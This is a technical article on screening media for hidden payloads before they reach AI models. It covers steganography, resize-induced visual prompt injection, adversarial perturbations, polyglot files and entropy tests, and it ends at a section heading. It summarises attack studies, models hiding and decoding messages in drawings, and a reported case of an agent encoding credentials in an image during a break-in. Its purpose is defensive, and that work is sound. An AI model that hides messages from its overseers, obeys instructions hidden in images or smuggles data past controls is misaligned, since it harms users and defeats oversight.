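# Screening images, audio and video for hidden or adversarial content before they reach an AI model

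## What can be hidden in media and how it reaches a model

Media screening is the automatic checking of images, recordings and video before an AI model processes them. The program that does this, called a screen, passes, flags or blocks each input. Chat assistants now accept photographs and voice messages, and software agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) take in screenshots and downloaded files that nobody has looked at first. Any of these can carry a payload, which is hidden content that the person supplying the file or message did not notice. The payload may be an instruction, a block of data or a pattern that distorts the model's answer.

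Steganography is the practice of hiding messages in ordinary objects. In its digital form, a sender hides a payload in an innocent file, called the cover, to produce a stego file. Steganalysis is the detection of such payloads, whether or not the analyst can read them. Classical steganography assumes a recipient who wants the message and knows where to look. An AI model has no arrangement with the sender, but it processes whatever it receives and may act on a sentence in the corner of a photograph. Which payloads matter therefore depends on what is still present when the file's content reaches the model.

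### How a computer stores a picture

A digital image is a grid of pixels. Each pixel normally has three numbers, for red, green and blue, and each number is stored in eight binary digits (bits), so it ranges from 0 to 255. A 1000 × 1000 pixel image has three million numbers, which take up three million bytes before compression.

The last of the eight digits is the least significant bit (LSB). In binary, 200 is 11001000, and changing the final digit makes it 201, a difference no viewer would notice. A sender who replaces the last bit of every value with one bit of a message can hide 375,000 bytes in that picture, roughly the text of a short novel.

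Whether those bits are preserved depends on the file format. PNG is lossless, so decoding gives back exactly the values that went in. JPEG is lossy. It splits the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of broad shading and fine texture, and rounds off the numbers in that description, the fine texture most heavily. The decoded picture looks the same, but its last bits are no longer the ones the sender wrote. Programs that hide data in JPEG files write into the rounded numbers instead. Data can be hidden in sound in much the same way as in pictures, since a recording is a long sequence of measurements, called samples, each with its own last bit.

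### From upload to model

Software first decodes the file, extracting the grid of pixels and leaving the rest behind. Anthropic's *Vision*, its developer guide to image input for Claude, lists JPEG, PNG, GIF and WebP as accepted formats. Claude uses only the first frame of an animation and receives no metadata, such as the camera, date or caption. OpenAI also withholds file names and metadata from its models. Around the same point, according to *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, Anthropic's service converts formats, corrects the image's orientation and turns PDF pages into images at dimensions the developer does not control.

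Next comes resizing, and here the services diverge. Claude models fall into two tiers, each with a limit on the longer side and a limit on the total number of small squares the image may fill. OpenAI's rules vary by model and by a "detail" setting that the developer chooses. By these published rules, one ordinary screenshot of 1920 × 1080 pixels arrives at four different sizes:

| Model and setting | Size after resizing (pixels) |
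|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1920 × 1080 (unchanged) |
| Other Claude models | 1456 × 819 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 1920 × 1080 (unchanged) |
| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 512 × 288 |
| GPT-5.1, default | 1365 × 768 |

The software then cuts the picture into squares. Claude's squares measure 28 × 28 pixels, and the service pads the right and bottom edges with empty space so that they fit. OpenAI's recent models use squares of 32 × 32 pixels, while some older ones count tiles of 512 × 512. Normalisation then puts the colour values on the scale used in the model's training. According to its documentation, mistralrs, a software library for running models, divides each value by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1, subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. With the mean and standard deviation both set to 0.5, a value of 200 becomes 0.569 and a value of 201 becomes 0.576. The least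 significant bit survives normalisation as a difference of less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Last, the vision encoder, the part of the model that handles pictures, turns the squares into the numbers that the language model works on. Each of Claude's squares holds 2,352 colour values and becomes a single token, the same unit a language model uses for text. How much detail gets through depends on the number of tokens. Google's *Media resolution* says that its Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models use, by default, about 1,120 tokens for a still image, 70 for a frame of video (a sixteenth as many) and 25 for a second of sound.

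Anyone who runs an open model can see each of these steps and repeat them exactly. *Preprocess*, a tutorial from Hugging Face, the main distributor of open models, lists resizing, normalising, correcting the colour channels and converting to numbers as the usual steps for images. Its speech example resamples recordings to 16,000 samples a second, the rate of the model's training data, which removes every tone above 8,000 hertz. Customers of a hosted model have only the provider's documentation, so a screen they build from it approximates these steps.

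### Five kinds of hidden content

Sorting payloads by who or what can read them shows which step of the path matters for each.

**Bytes left in the file container.** A file can hold metadata fields, unused sections or data added after the picture's official end. Decoding discards these bytes, so on the documented Claude and OpenAI paths they never reach the model as part of an image. They can still reach it as text if another program reads the file. An agent that can run code may print the metadata, and an application may deliberately copy a caption field into the prompt. The later frames of an animated GIF also belong in this category, because Claude's path drops them.

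**A model can read text that a person overlooks** because it is faint, tiny or tucked into a busy background. Such text can survive every processing step, although Anthropic warns developers that resizing may make text less legible and that heavy JPEG compression can make it difficult to read. The move to larger inputs helps attackers, because a model that receives a screenshot at full size can read smaller print than one that receives it at 512 × 288. A PNG pixel can also have a fourth value that makes it transparent. Some conversions drop that value, which turns a colour no viewer saw into an ordinary pixel.

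**Content that appears only after resizing.** In this attack, resizing the image produces the payload. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, report images whose instruction their test could not recover at 512 × 512 pixels but could after heavy shrinking. The attack succeeded 58.75% of the time on average across four closed models, but changed the behaviour of web agents in only about 4% of cases. Such an image may work against one row of the table above and not another. A person or screening tool that checks only the original can miss the instruction. The remedy is to shrink the image first, screen the result and send that same result to the model. Anthropic also lets developers mark an image so that the service rejects it if it is too large instead of silently shrinking it.

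**Optimised perturbations** are changes to pixels or sound samples, usually small, that an attacker computes to push a model towards a chosen output. A person notices only noise or nothing at all, but the model's encoder responds to the pattern. The pattern survives decoding from a lossless file. Resizing and lossy compression can weaken it by altering the exact values it depends on, though an attacker who knows the target's input size can prepare for that. *Multi-Faceted Attack* (2025) used separate image versions for models with lower and higher input resolutions. Its looser setting allowed a colour value to change by up to half its range, so the changes were far from subtle and gave a screen more to detect.

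**Some hidden data can be read only with a decoding program.** The standard example is a message in the least significant bits, which nobody can see and which takes software to collect in the right order. Lossy compression destroys the message, and so does resizing, which blends neighbouring pixels. If the file is lossless and below the size limit, the bits reach the encoder intact, as the tiny differences worked out above, but experiments are needed to find out whether a model can make anything of them. An agent with a code tool can run the decoding program if something persuades it to.

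### What a screen measures and how it fails

A fingerprint is a small set of measurements that a screen uses to decide whether an input looks suspicious. These might include byte entropy, edge density and statistics on the last bits. Byte entropy measures how evenly the 256 possible byte values occur, from 0 bits per byte when a file repeats a single value to 8 when all values are equally common. Edge density is the share of pixels at which brightness changes by more than a set threshold. All of these measurements take little computation, and none requires interpreting the picture.

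A hash is a short code computed from a file, and identical files always produce the same code. A service that keeps the hashes of known bad files can therefore recognise exact copies immediately. However, changing a single byte produces an entirely different cryptographic hash. Perceptual hashes summarise the coarse appearance of a picture, so they tolerate recompression and small edits, but they too can only match an input against a list. A fingerprint may include a hash, but its other entries are what help with files nobody has seen before.

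Every screen flags some innocent inputs (false positives) and passes some that carry a payload (missed detections). Moving a threshold to reduce one usually increases the other. If a screen flags 1% of innocent inputs (its false-positive rate), a service that receives 100,000 innocent pictures a day stops or delays 1,000 of them. Missed detections are harder to count because nobody reports them. They also increase when an adaptive attacker, who knows the screen, designs inputs to pass it. Good results on a fixed collection of old attacks are weak evidence of how the screen will perform against such an attacker.

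### Who runs screens

Chat service providers run some checks themselves. OpenAI, for example, blocks users from submitting CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. Content moderation is a more familiar check, but it can miss adversarial images. *Multi-Faceted Attack* tested its adversarial images on LlamaGuard-Vision, an image moderation model, which flagged none of them. The paper explains that such models look for violence or explicit content and were never meant to find instructions inside a harmless-looking picture. It left image moderators out of its main tests because few production systems used them in November 2025.

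Filters on typed text are not enough to catch instructions hidden in images. Schneider's *Multimodal prompt injection* points out that the model converts an image directly into numbers and merges them with the text, so an instruction in the image can take effect before any text filter checks it. For agents, screening is largely the responsibility of the developer who builds them. For instance, Anthropic's service rejects oversized screenshots from its computer-use tools, so the developer's own code has to shrink them, and it can naturally screen them at the same step.

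The usual reference for such developers is a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, published by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026). The current edition came out on 3 August 2026. Prompt injection, an input that makes a model behave in ways the developer did not intend, heads the list. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI agents, the entry says that the input need not come from a user, be readable by a human or be visible on screen, and that it can arrive through images and audio tracks. The new edition adds attacks that hide instructions in an image or audio file. The previous version, OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, had already described multimodal attacks as hard to detect with current techniques and called for more research on defences.

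How often this happens in practice is much less clear. OWASP based its 2026 ranking three quarters on a vote among practitioners and one quarter on a record of 7,714 incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on the incident record alone. OWASP attributes this to teams defending against it so heavily that few clean cases reach public databases. That may be right, but the figures would look the same if attacks were uncommon. The explanation is also weakest for images and audio, which Invicti calls a mostly undefended route.

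OWASP acknowledges that no reliable way to prevent prompt injection exists, according to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports the resulting advice, which is to assume that an attacker will eventually get an instruction past the model's defences, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach. Screening then reduces the number of attacks that get through, and the limits on the model reduce the harm from those that do.

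A defender setting up a screening system does best to start by asking which payloads can do harm, and especially whether a model can read a message in the lowest bits, because the answer determines how much effort bit statistics deserve. The file's structure and leftover bytes come next, because those checks take the least work. The defender can then inspect the visible image at the size the model will receive, run statistical tests for hidden bits, and apply detectors for optimised perturbations and repeated attempts. Audio and video need versions of the same checks. The defender needs these measurements before setting thresholds, choosing which doubtful inputs to clean instead of classifying, and testing the whole system against an attacker who knows how it works.

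## Can a model read a message hidden in the lowest bits?

A message hidden in the least significant bits (LSBs) should be close to unreadable through a model's vision encoder, but an agent that can run code on the original file can read it perfectly if something prompts it to look. Published tests appear to conflict, partly because the model was told to look in only some of them.

### Why the vision encoder should lose the message

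Resizing is the first obstacle. Suppose a sender sets a block of four neighbouring values to 200, 201, 201 and 200, so that their last bits spell 0110. Halving the picture's width and height replaces the four values with their average, 200.5. The message 1001 would give 201, 200, 200 and 201, which have the same average, so no reader can tell the two messages apart afterwards. Rounding to a whole number then discards most of the remaining information. Resizing software usually blends more than four pixels at a time, which mixes the bits further.

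Many images are no longer resized, however, because the newest models accept an ordinary screenshot at full size. A message hidden in a lossless PNG then reaches the model intact, so the argument that the model can't read it depends on how the encoder handles very small differences in pixel values.

Changing a colour value by 1 on the 0–255 scale changes its normalised value by about 0.008. A typical encoder first computes many weighted sums of all the colour values in a square, each with different learned weights. Overwriting every last bit in one of Claude's squares changes about half of its 2,352 colour values, some up and some down, so the changes mostly cancel. If all the weights were the same size, 1,176 such changes in random directions would typically shift a sum by about 0.27 times that size, compared with 9.2 times if they all pushed the sum the same way. An optimised perturbation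 can steer a model with tiny changes because the attacker computes the direction of each one, whereas the letters of a hidden sentence determine its bits without regard to the encoder.

To read the message, the model would also have to keep the bits separate and in order. A message of 100 characters takes 800 bits. Written along the top row of the picture at three bits per pixel, it covers 267 pixels and falls into ten of Claude's squares, with up to 84 bits in each. The encoder would have to preserve 84 separate differences of 0.008 inside a single token that also has to describe everything else in the square. Training does little to encourage this, because the last bits of an ordinary photograph are mostly camera noise.

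This argument is not a proof. Neural networks trained to detect hidden data do pick up signals this weak, so an encoder trained to read them might succeed. The argument is only a reason to expect that an encoder trained on ordinary pictures will not have learned to read them, and this needs testing.

### What changes when an agent can run code

A program that opens the original file reads a value of 201 as 201. It doesn't average the values or pass them through an encoder, so it only needs to collect the last bits in the right order. In April 2026, Failure First, an AI safety research project, evaluated ST3GG, an open-source toolkit for hiding and finding data. The project hid data in a 512 × 512 picture using six arrangements that wrote the bits in sequence, and recovered the data without error from all six. One bit per pixel in a single colour channel was enough to hold 32 kilobytes.

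The program does not need to know in advance how the bits are arranged. ST3GG includes a function that tries every sequential arrangement it supports and reports those that produce readable text, and in the evaluation it identified the right one. An attacker can defeat this search by scattering the bits in an order generated from a secret number. The agent then needs that number too, so the attacker has to deliver it by some other path that a screen can monitor.

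Current models can also work out an unfamiliar code for themselves, as Kezin, 13ryanC (Bryan Chan) and colleagues (2026) found in *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?* They asked Claude Fable 5.1 to hide each of fifty short messages in an ordinary-looking drawing, without telling it how. Fable wrote the drawings as SVG, a format that describes a picture as a list of shapes. A fresh session of Fable then received only a screenshot of each drawing and had to say whether it contained a message and, if so, what the message was.

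The second session recovered 39 of the 50 messages. GPT-6 Astra, from a different company, recovered 44 from the same drawings, and Fable recovered 42 of 50 messages that Astra had hidden. With only 50 drawings, the gap between 39 and 44 may be due to chance.

The decoders used code. Dellinger (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars*, reports that the researchers told them to look for messages and let them use Python. Clubic's *Une IA d’Anthropic cache un message dans les étoiles* describes one session that wrote a program to measure every star in a night scene, noticed that each star's vertical position was a multiple of five, and worked out that the height stood for a letter. The results therefore don't show how much a model could have read without code.

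None of these messages was in the lowest bits, so a test of those bits would find nothing unusual in the drawings. Fable coded letters as the heights of buildings, stars or other objects in 33 of the 50 drawings, and elsewhere used tilt, Morse code, colour, or patterns of lit and unlit objects. According to Clubic, the height codes usually survived the screenshot but the colour codes mostly did not. Messages that depend on exact colour values are fragile, and LSB messages depend on them more than any other kind.

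Agents have also stored data in images outside the laboratory. Clubic, citing OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, says that an OpenAI agent turned a server's response into an image and then decoded it to recover cloud storage credentials. That agent had made the image itself and knew the encoding, so although the case is good evidence of ability, it is poor evidence that an agent would look for a stranger's payload. Dellinger notes that one user had to give Fable and Astra quite leading prompts before they found the message in the study's own example picture.

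Turning off code does not fully rule out a model reading the lowest bits. Eam and Skye (2026), in *What Did Astra See?*, saved the colour values of a 100 × 150 pixel picture as a text file of 45,000 numbers, with no indication of the picture's width. They asked GPT-6 Astra what the file was and told it to use no tool except the one needed to read it. Astra correctly guessed that it was a playing card, probably the jack of spades. It got the card right again when they narrowed the picture to 94 pixels. Recognising a card from broad patterns of colour is much easier than collecting hundreds of bits in order. Still, a list of exact values reveals the lowest bit of each one, since an odd number ends in 1 in binary and an even number in 0, so a model with access to the file's raw values does not need its vision encoder to read them.

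### The conflicting tests

*Implicit Jailbreak Attacks via Cross-Modal Information Concealment on Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates above 90% on two commercial models of that time. An attack counted as successful if it worked within five attempts, and accompanying text directed the model to the image.

*Invisible Injections* (Pathade, 2025) claims more broadly that models pick up and follow hidden instructions during normal image processing. The paper tested eight models, including GPT-4V, Claude and the open model LLaVA, on twelve sets of images. All the models are now old. It reports a success rate of 24.3% (±3.2 points) for a framework that combines three ways of hiding text: writing it into the last bits, writing it into the rounded numbers that JPEG uses, and using a neural network trained to hide data. If the result held for the last bits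 alone, an LSB screen would be very useful even for a chatbot without tools.

The paper's description gives reasons to doubt that the three techniques reinforce one another. If they did, the combined framework should have done better than its best part, but methods based on the neural network reached up to 31.8%, more than the combination. This may be because each technique carries a different fragment of the instruction, so a model would need to read all three to recover it.

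Blending also damages the hidden message. The framework takes a weighted average of three altered versions of the picture, with each weight between 0.1 and 0.8, so a last-bit change of 1 shrinks to between 0.1 and 0.8. It is then added to the changes from the other two versions and rounded to a whole number, so the last bit of the result no longer reliably matches the message. As described, the combined pictures do not contain an ordinary LSB message, so 24.3% cannot be the rate at which models read one.

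The reported distortion also leaves room for changes larger than the lowest bit. Pathade's pictures keep a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of how closely an altered picture matches the original, above 38 decibels. Higher means closer. Overwriting the lowest bit of every value changes about half the values by one, which gives about 51 decibels. A floor of 38 decibels permits roughly twenty times as much squared error, or a typical change of about three levels per value. Changes of that size are much more likely to affect an encoder.

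Pathade counts an attack as successful if the model's behaviour changes in a way consistent with the hidden instruction. This is a looser standard than recovering the text, because a distorted picture can change an answer without the model having read anything. Pathade also quotes an earlier study in which Kimura and colleagues put visible instructions into images and redirected GPT-4V in 15.8% of cases. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it would be odd for invisible instructions to work better than legible ones.

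The evaluation by Failure First reached the opposite result, reporting that none of the multimodal models it tried decoded an LSB payload from the picture alone without being prompted to. This fits the argument about encoders, but the post does not name the models or give the number of attempts. That number matters because zero successes in 30 attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as about 10%, and zero in 300 with a rate as high as about 1%.

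Failure First also says that a file name telling the model to decode the picture triggers the behaviour. This is a hypothesis, since it lists trying such names on current models as further work. It would apply only where the model sees the file name, such as when an application copies it into the prompt or an agent lists the contents of a folder.

Pathade's result and the Failure First result therefore conflict less than they appear to. Pathade's mostly concerns stronger changes than LSB hiding makes, while the Failure First result concerns a picture given to the model with no hint. Neither shows a vision encoder reading a message from the lowest bits, and the Failure First result is reported in too little detail to rule it out.

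### An experiment that would settle the matter

The missing test would give a model the same stego images once with its tools on and once with them off. The payload should be a random string of eight letters, because there are about 209 billion possible strings and the model would be very unlikely to guess the right one. The string should also be harmless. In jailbreak studies, a model may read a hidden instruction and refuse to follow it, which can look the same as failing to read it. Each answer would be scored on whether it matches the string exactly.

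| What the model has | What recovering the string would show |
|---|---|
| The picture only, with no tools | The vision encoder passes on last bits |
| The picture and its raw values as text, with no code | The model can work out the bits without a program |
| The picture and code that can open the original file | The model thought to look, and could decode |

Each row needs two prompts, one telling the model that the picture may contain a hidden message and one asking only for a description of the picture. The difference between the two results measures how much they depend on the hint. This matters most for agents, because an attacker normally cannot write the user's request.

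The pictures need controls as well. The researchers should include the untouched cover and a copy with random last bits, to show whether the disturbance alone changes a model's answers. A copy with the string printed legibly would confirm that the model reports text it can see. They should also run the picture at two sizes, one that the service leaves unchanged and one just above its limit. If a model without tools recovered strings only from the first, the message would almost certainly have come through the encoder. Three hundred pictures per condition would be enough to tell a 1% rate from a 5% rate.

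Until someone runs such a test, the value of an LSB screen depends on what the model can do with the file. If a chatbot receives only the picture, the chi-square and RS tests, two statistical checks for overwritten last bits, guard against a payload that probably does nothing. Screening for faint text is a better use of the same effort. If an agent can run code on the original file, an attacker can use an LSB payload against it, but only if something tells the agent to decode the payload. The defender can look for that instruction in the visible picture, the prompt and the file name, and can give the agent's tools a recompressed copy that no longer contains the message.

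## Checking the file: structure, leftover data and byte entropy

The checks that take the least computation examine the file's raw bytes without decoding the image. They can reveal whether the file matches its declared type and whether it contains anything besides the image, but they can't detect a short message hidden in the pixels. They matter most when an agent can open the original file, because decoding discards leftover bytes before the image reaches a model's vision encoder.

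### Type and structure

The sender chooses a file's name and declared type, so the first bytes are better evidence of what it is. Every PNG begins with the same eight bytes, called its signature, and JPEG, GIF and WebP files have their own signatures. *Where the Polyglots Are* (Koch, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that `file`, a standard program that reads these signatures, was extremely accurate at naming the first format in a file.

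Attackers mislabel files. *The Pulse of Fileless Cryptojacking Attacks* (2024) describes malicious Windows scripts disguised as .jpg images. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found spyware called LANDFALL in malformed DNG files, a raw camera format based on TIFF. The files had .jpg and .jpeg extensions and were named like WhatsApp photographs. A screen that accepts only the four formats Claude takes would have rejected them.

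Harmless files are mislabelled too. Koch and colleagues removed files from their collection of ordinary downloads because the extension did not match the contents, such as a JPEG saved as .png. A screen can relabel a file if it accepts both the labelled type and the actual type, and block the file if it does not accept the actual type.

LANDFALL also shows why these checks should come before decoding. The spyware exploited a flaw in the library that Samsung phones use to decode images. iTnews' *Commercial spyware targeted Samsung Galaxy users for months* reports that the attacks went on for at least seven months before Samsung fixed the flaw in April 2025, and that victims may not have had to open the picture. A screening tool that decodes a file before checking its structure is exposed to similar flaws. Even after the check, it should decode the file in an isolated process.

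The next step is to parse the file strictly. After the signature, a PNG is a series of blocks called chunks, each with a length, a four-letter type, some data and a checksum. W3C's *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)* requires a header chunk (IHDR) first, then the compressed pixels (IDAT), and an end chunk (IEND) last. A strict parser checks the order, length and checksum of every chunk. The checksums only catch accidental damage, because anyone who alters a chunk can recompute them.

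The parser can also check the amount of pixel data. A non-interlaced 1000 × 1000 8-bit RGB image must decompress to exactly 3,001,000 bytes: three million colour values, plus one byte per row recording how the encoder prepared that row. The compressed data should also end where the last IDAT chunk ends. Some encoders leave unused bytes between the two, and W3C advises decoders to ignore them, so ordinary viewers give no warning.

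Strict parsing produces false alarms. A GitHub user complained that a parser rejected pictures made by the video tool ffmpeg because they had data after the end chunk, although other programs opened them. In another bug report, the Go programming language's PNG decoder refused map images that ended with an extra, empty pixel chunk, which the standard allows. Decoders also differ in how strict they are. Truta, an editor of the PNG standard, explained in April 2025 that libpng, a widely used PNG library, separates errors that stop decoding from "benign" ones. A parser's rejection is therefore a reason to inspect or rewrite the file, but seldom enough to block it.

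A file can also pass a strict parser and still carry a payload. Under the PNG standard, encoders may add private chunks, and an unknown chunk marked as optional is never an error. The screen therefore needs a list of expected chunk types and should flag any others.

### Data after the end

A PNG officially ends at its IEND chunk, a JPEG at a two-byte marker called EOI (end of image), and a GIF at a similar one-byte marker. A WebP header records the file's length. The screen finds the official end of the file and counts the bytes after it. This count would have exposed the ZIP archive that Unit 42 found after the image data in the LANDFALL files.

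Many JPEG photographs contain a small preview that is itself a JPEG with its own end marker, so a program that stops at the first end marker mistakes most of the photograph for leftover data. The parser has to follow the recorded length of each section instead. *Stegomalware* (2021), a survey of malware hidden in images, notes that JPEG also has reserved sections that can hold extra information, and a screen should list those as well.

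Leftover data can be harmless. For example, some phones store a short video after the end of a JPEG so that the picture can move. The screening tool should therefore identify leftover data by its file signature or, if it has none, by its entropy.

### Files valid in two formats

A polyglot is a file that is valid in two or more formats. Polyglots can exist because programs read files differently. An image decoder starts at the first byte and stops at the end marker, while a ZIP reader looks for an index at the end of the file, so a picture followed by a ZIP archive can be valid as both.

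Koch and colleagues describe four ways to combine two files into a polyglot, a single file that is valid in both formats. The second file can follow the first, sit inside its comment fields or fill its unused padding, or each file can sit inside the other's comments. Counting leftover bytes detects only the first arrangement. The researchers searched public reports of attacks and found 15 that used polyglots, most often disguised as images.

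Ordinary security tools do poorly on files that are valid in more than one format. Koch and colleagues cite an earlier test in which four commercial products caught none of 199 malicious files that were both a JPEG and a Java program. They think the products probably identified each file as a JPEG and never examined the Java part.

The same team trained PolyConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, to recognise polyglots. They report an F1 score of 99.20%, compared with 93.32% for the best existing tool. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged files that are polyglots) with recall (the share of polyglots that are flagged).

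Those scores are hard to apply to a real service, because the test set held 213,109 polyglots and only 9,975 ordinary files. A program that flagged every file in that set would score about 97.7%, if F1 is computed in the usual way. PolyConv could get its score even if it flagged a third of the ordinary files, though its other results suggest that it flags far fewer. A service that receives almost only ordinary files should still measure the false-positive rate on its own uploads.

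The team also wrote fixed rules for finding foreign content in images. The rules caught 82.08% of the polyglots, and their F1 of 90.15% implies that almost everything they flagged was a polyglot. They did worst on script languages, which have no required signature. PolyConv reads only a limited number of bytes, so it can miss a second file that comes after a large enough first one.

### Metadata and file names

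PNG has three kinds of text chunk, two of which can hold compressed text that a search of the raw bytes can miss. The screen has to decompress any compressed text and then run every text field through the filter it uses for typed input. W3C recommends leaving text shorter than 1,024 bytes uncompressed, so a short compressed comment is slightly unusual.

The file name should go through the same filter, since Failure First suspected that a name could prompt a model to decode a hidden message. An application can avoid the problem by giving each upload a neutral name.

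ST3GG, the toolkit that Failure First evaluated, can hide data in metadata, in file names and after a PNG's end chunk. Its detection functions inspect PNG chunks and extract encoded strings from metadata. Its makers advertise no missed detections on known techniques, but the test files are the toolkit's own examples, so they are weak evidence of how well it finds payloads made with other software.

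### Calculating byte entropy

Byte entropy helps identify the kind of data in an unknown block. It is H = −Σ p(b) log₂ p(b), where p(b) is the share of bytes with value b and the sum runs over every value that occurs.

In the eight bytes "aaaabbcd", the letter a makes up half, b a quarter, and c and d an eighth each, so the entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits per byte. The order of the bytes doesn't matter, so "abacabad" has the same entropy. A file that repeatedly counts from 0 to 255 has the maximum entropy of 8 bits per byte, even though its next byte is always predictable.

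A single entropy value for a whole file can hide a small block, so analysts often measure entropy in a fixed-length window that slides along the file. *Fingerprinting Cryptographic Protocols with Key Exchange using an Entropy Measure* (2017) found that 16-byte windows gave a jumpy curve, while long windows blurred random and ordered regions together. It used 32-byte windows because its shortest target was 28 bytes long.

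Measured entropy is also too low for short windows. Sixteen bytes can contain at most 16 different values, so their entropy can't exceed 4 even if they are perfectly random. In longer windows, some values still turn up more often than others by chance, which lowers the measured entropy. For windows of about a thousand bytes or more, the measured entropy of random data falls short of 8 by roughly 184 divided by the number of bytes. That gives 7.95 for 4,096 bytes and 7.91 for 2,048. A window of 256 random bytes averages about 7.17.

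An entropy cutoff that suits one block length therefore fails at another. A cutoff of 7.95 bits per byte would flag most random blocks of 4,096 bytes but almost none of 2,048 bytes. The shortfall below 8 bits is predictable, and *Measuring Privacy Leakage for IDS Rules* (2013) points out that an analyst can correct for it.

### Why the entropy of a whole image says little

PNG and JPEG files are compressed, which removes repetition and leaves their byte values almost evenly spread. Lee and Lee (2022), in *A Method for Neutralizing Entropy Measurement-Based Ransomware Detection Technologies Using Encoding Algorithms*, measured an average byte entropy of 7.83 for JPEG files and 7.99 for the same files after encryption. Plain text files averaged 4.05.

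The gap between 7.83 and 7.99 is too small to be useful because individual pictures vary. *Comparison of Entropy Calculation Methods for Ransomware Encrypted File Identification* (Davies, Macfarlane and Buchanan, 2022) tested ways to separate encrypted files from ordinary ones on 5,000 examples of each type. One method flagged any file with entropy above 7.95. Another used a chi-square test, which measures how far the counts of the byte values are from equal. The table gives the share of ordinary images that each method flagged as encrypted.

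| Image format | Entropy above 7.95 | Chi-square test on bytes |
|---|---|---|
| BMP (usually uncompressed) | 0% | 0% |
| TIFF | 10% | 0% |
| GIF | 23% | 0% |
| JPEG | 48% | 0% |
| PNG | 65% | 0% |
| WebP | 85% | 37% |

The chi-square test does better than entropy because it takes length into account. Random bytes give a total of about 255 however long the file is, while even slightly uneven byte counts give a total that grows with the file. A million-byte file with an entropy of 7.95 looks almost random, but its chi-square total is roughly 70,000. The advantage shrinks on short pieces. In *Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data*, De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues (2021) found that existing tests could not reliably separate compressed from encrypted fragments of 512 to 8,192 bytes. Their neural network reached about 82% accuracy on the shortest fragments and 92% on the longest.

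Even a perfect test for encryption would not find a short message in the pixels. A 142-byte message in the lowest bits of a 1000 × 1000 RGB image takes up 1,136 of 3,000,000 bits, or 0.04%. About half of those bits already have the right value, so the sender changes only about 568 colour values, each by one. This can shift the entropy of the pixel values by at most about 0.004 bits, and normally shifts it far less. The entropy of the compressed file doesn't help either, because it is close to 8 bits per byte with or without the message.

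A message that fills every lowest bit is easier to notice in a plain drawing than in a photograph. The drawing might compress to a few thousand bytes, but with random data in all its lowest bits it can't compress below 375,000, so an unusually large file for a simple picture is worth flagging. A photograph's lowest bits are mostly noise already, so its file barely grows.

### Where entropy helps

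Entropy is more useful on blocks that should not look random, or should not be there. Leftover data that measures 0 is padding with a single repeated value. English text usually measures between 4 and 5, and a long enough archive or encrypted block comes close to 8. Base64, a way of writing any data with 64 printable characters, can't exceed 6, and Lee and Lee measured averages of almost exactly 6.0 for most encrypted files converted to Base64. A comment field near 6 is therefore suspicious, because captions and camera details score lower. An attacker can pad or re-encode a payload to bring its entropy down to that of text, so a low score doesn't rule out a hidden payload.

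A program can also collect the lowest bits of an image eight at a time to form a stream of bytes. In the 1000 × 1000 example, the stream is 375,000 bytes long and the message occupies only 142 of them, so it hardly changes the entropy of the whole stream. The difference is clearer in a 128-byte window over the message, because English text of that length averages about 4 bits per byte, compared with about 6.5 for random bytes.

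Plain English text is easier to recognise. In ASCII, the standard code for English letters and punctuation, every character has a number below 128, so the top bit of each byte is always 0. In random data the top bit is 0 half the time, so the chance that 48 bytes in a row all have a top bit of 0 is one in 280 trillion. Even with three million possible starting points in each picture, only about one in a hundred million pictures with random lowest bits would contain such a run. The screen has to repeat the search for each arrangement of colours and bits, and searching 120 arrangements raises the rate to about one in 800,000.

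A black border in a real picture has a value of 0 everywhere, so its lowest bits also produce long runs of zeros. Measuring entropy identifies these cases, since a run of identical bytes has an entropy of 0. Russian or Chinese text also contains bytes whose top bit is 1, but its usual encoding, UTF-8, follows strict patterns that random bytes rarely match for long.

In a photograph, 142 encrypted bytes hidden in the lowest bits look like the noise around them. Scattering a message's bits in a secret order has much the same effect, because each assembled byte then mixes message and noise. An encrypted message does stand out in a flat graphic, such as a logo on white, because the untouched lowest bits around it repeat. For photographs, the screen has to test the pixel values instead.

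### Malware hidden in images

Most experience with hidden payloads comes from malware, where the image usually does nothing by itself. A program already on the victim's computer extracts the payload and runs it. These cases matter for AI systems because an agent with a code tool could do the same.

Koch and colleagues describe a 2021 attack linked to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. A Word document saved a PNG to disk and converted it to BMP, an uncompressed format. The BMP was also a valid Windows script. The PNG's compression had hidden the script, so a search of the PNG's bytes would have found nothing. A screen should therefore repeat its search for foreign signatures and script text on the decoded pixels.

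Some formats can hold several images in one file. *Favicon Trojans* (2025) examines ICO, the format of the small icons that browsers show beside page titles. A browser can display one image from an ICO file while a larger one carries hidden code, so the screen has to check every image in the file.

Trained detectors have high reported detection rates. *Favicon Trojans* cites a neural network that recognised images carrying malware with nearly 100% accuracy in controlled tests, even when the payload was compressed or encoded. Such tests usually take the training and test images from the same collection, and accuracy tends to fall on images from other sources.

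*Information technology for detecting hidden threats in multimedia*, presented by Denysiuk, Savenko and colleagues at a workshop in July 2026, describes a more elaborate detector. It combines an analysis of fine detail in the picture with a record of what the computer does while processing the file, such as starting programs or writing to another program's memory. The paper reports 97.4% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 0.8%. A service that used the detector would have to open every file and monitor the computer as it did so. A caption that gives an agent instructions doesn't start a program or write to memory, so the detector would have little evidence of it, and the text filter on metadata would have to catch it.

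## Checking the picture: edge density, faint text and resizing

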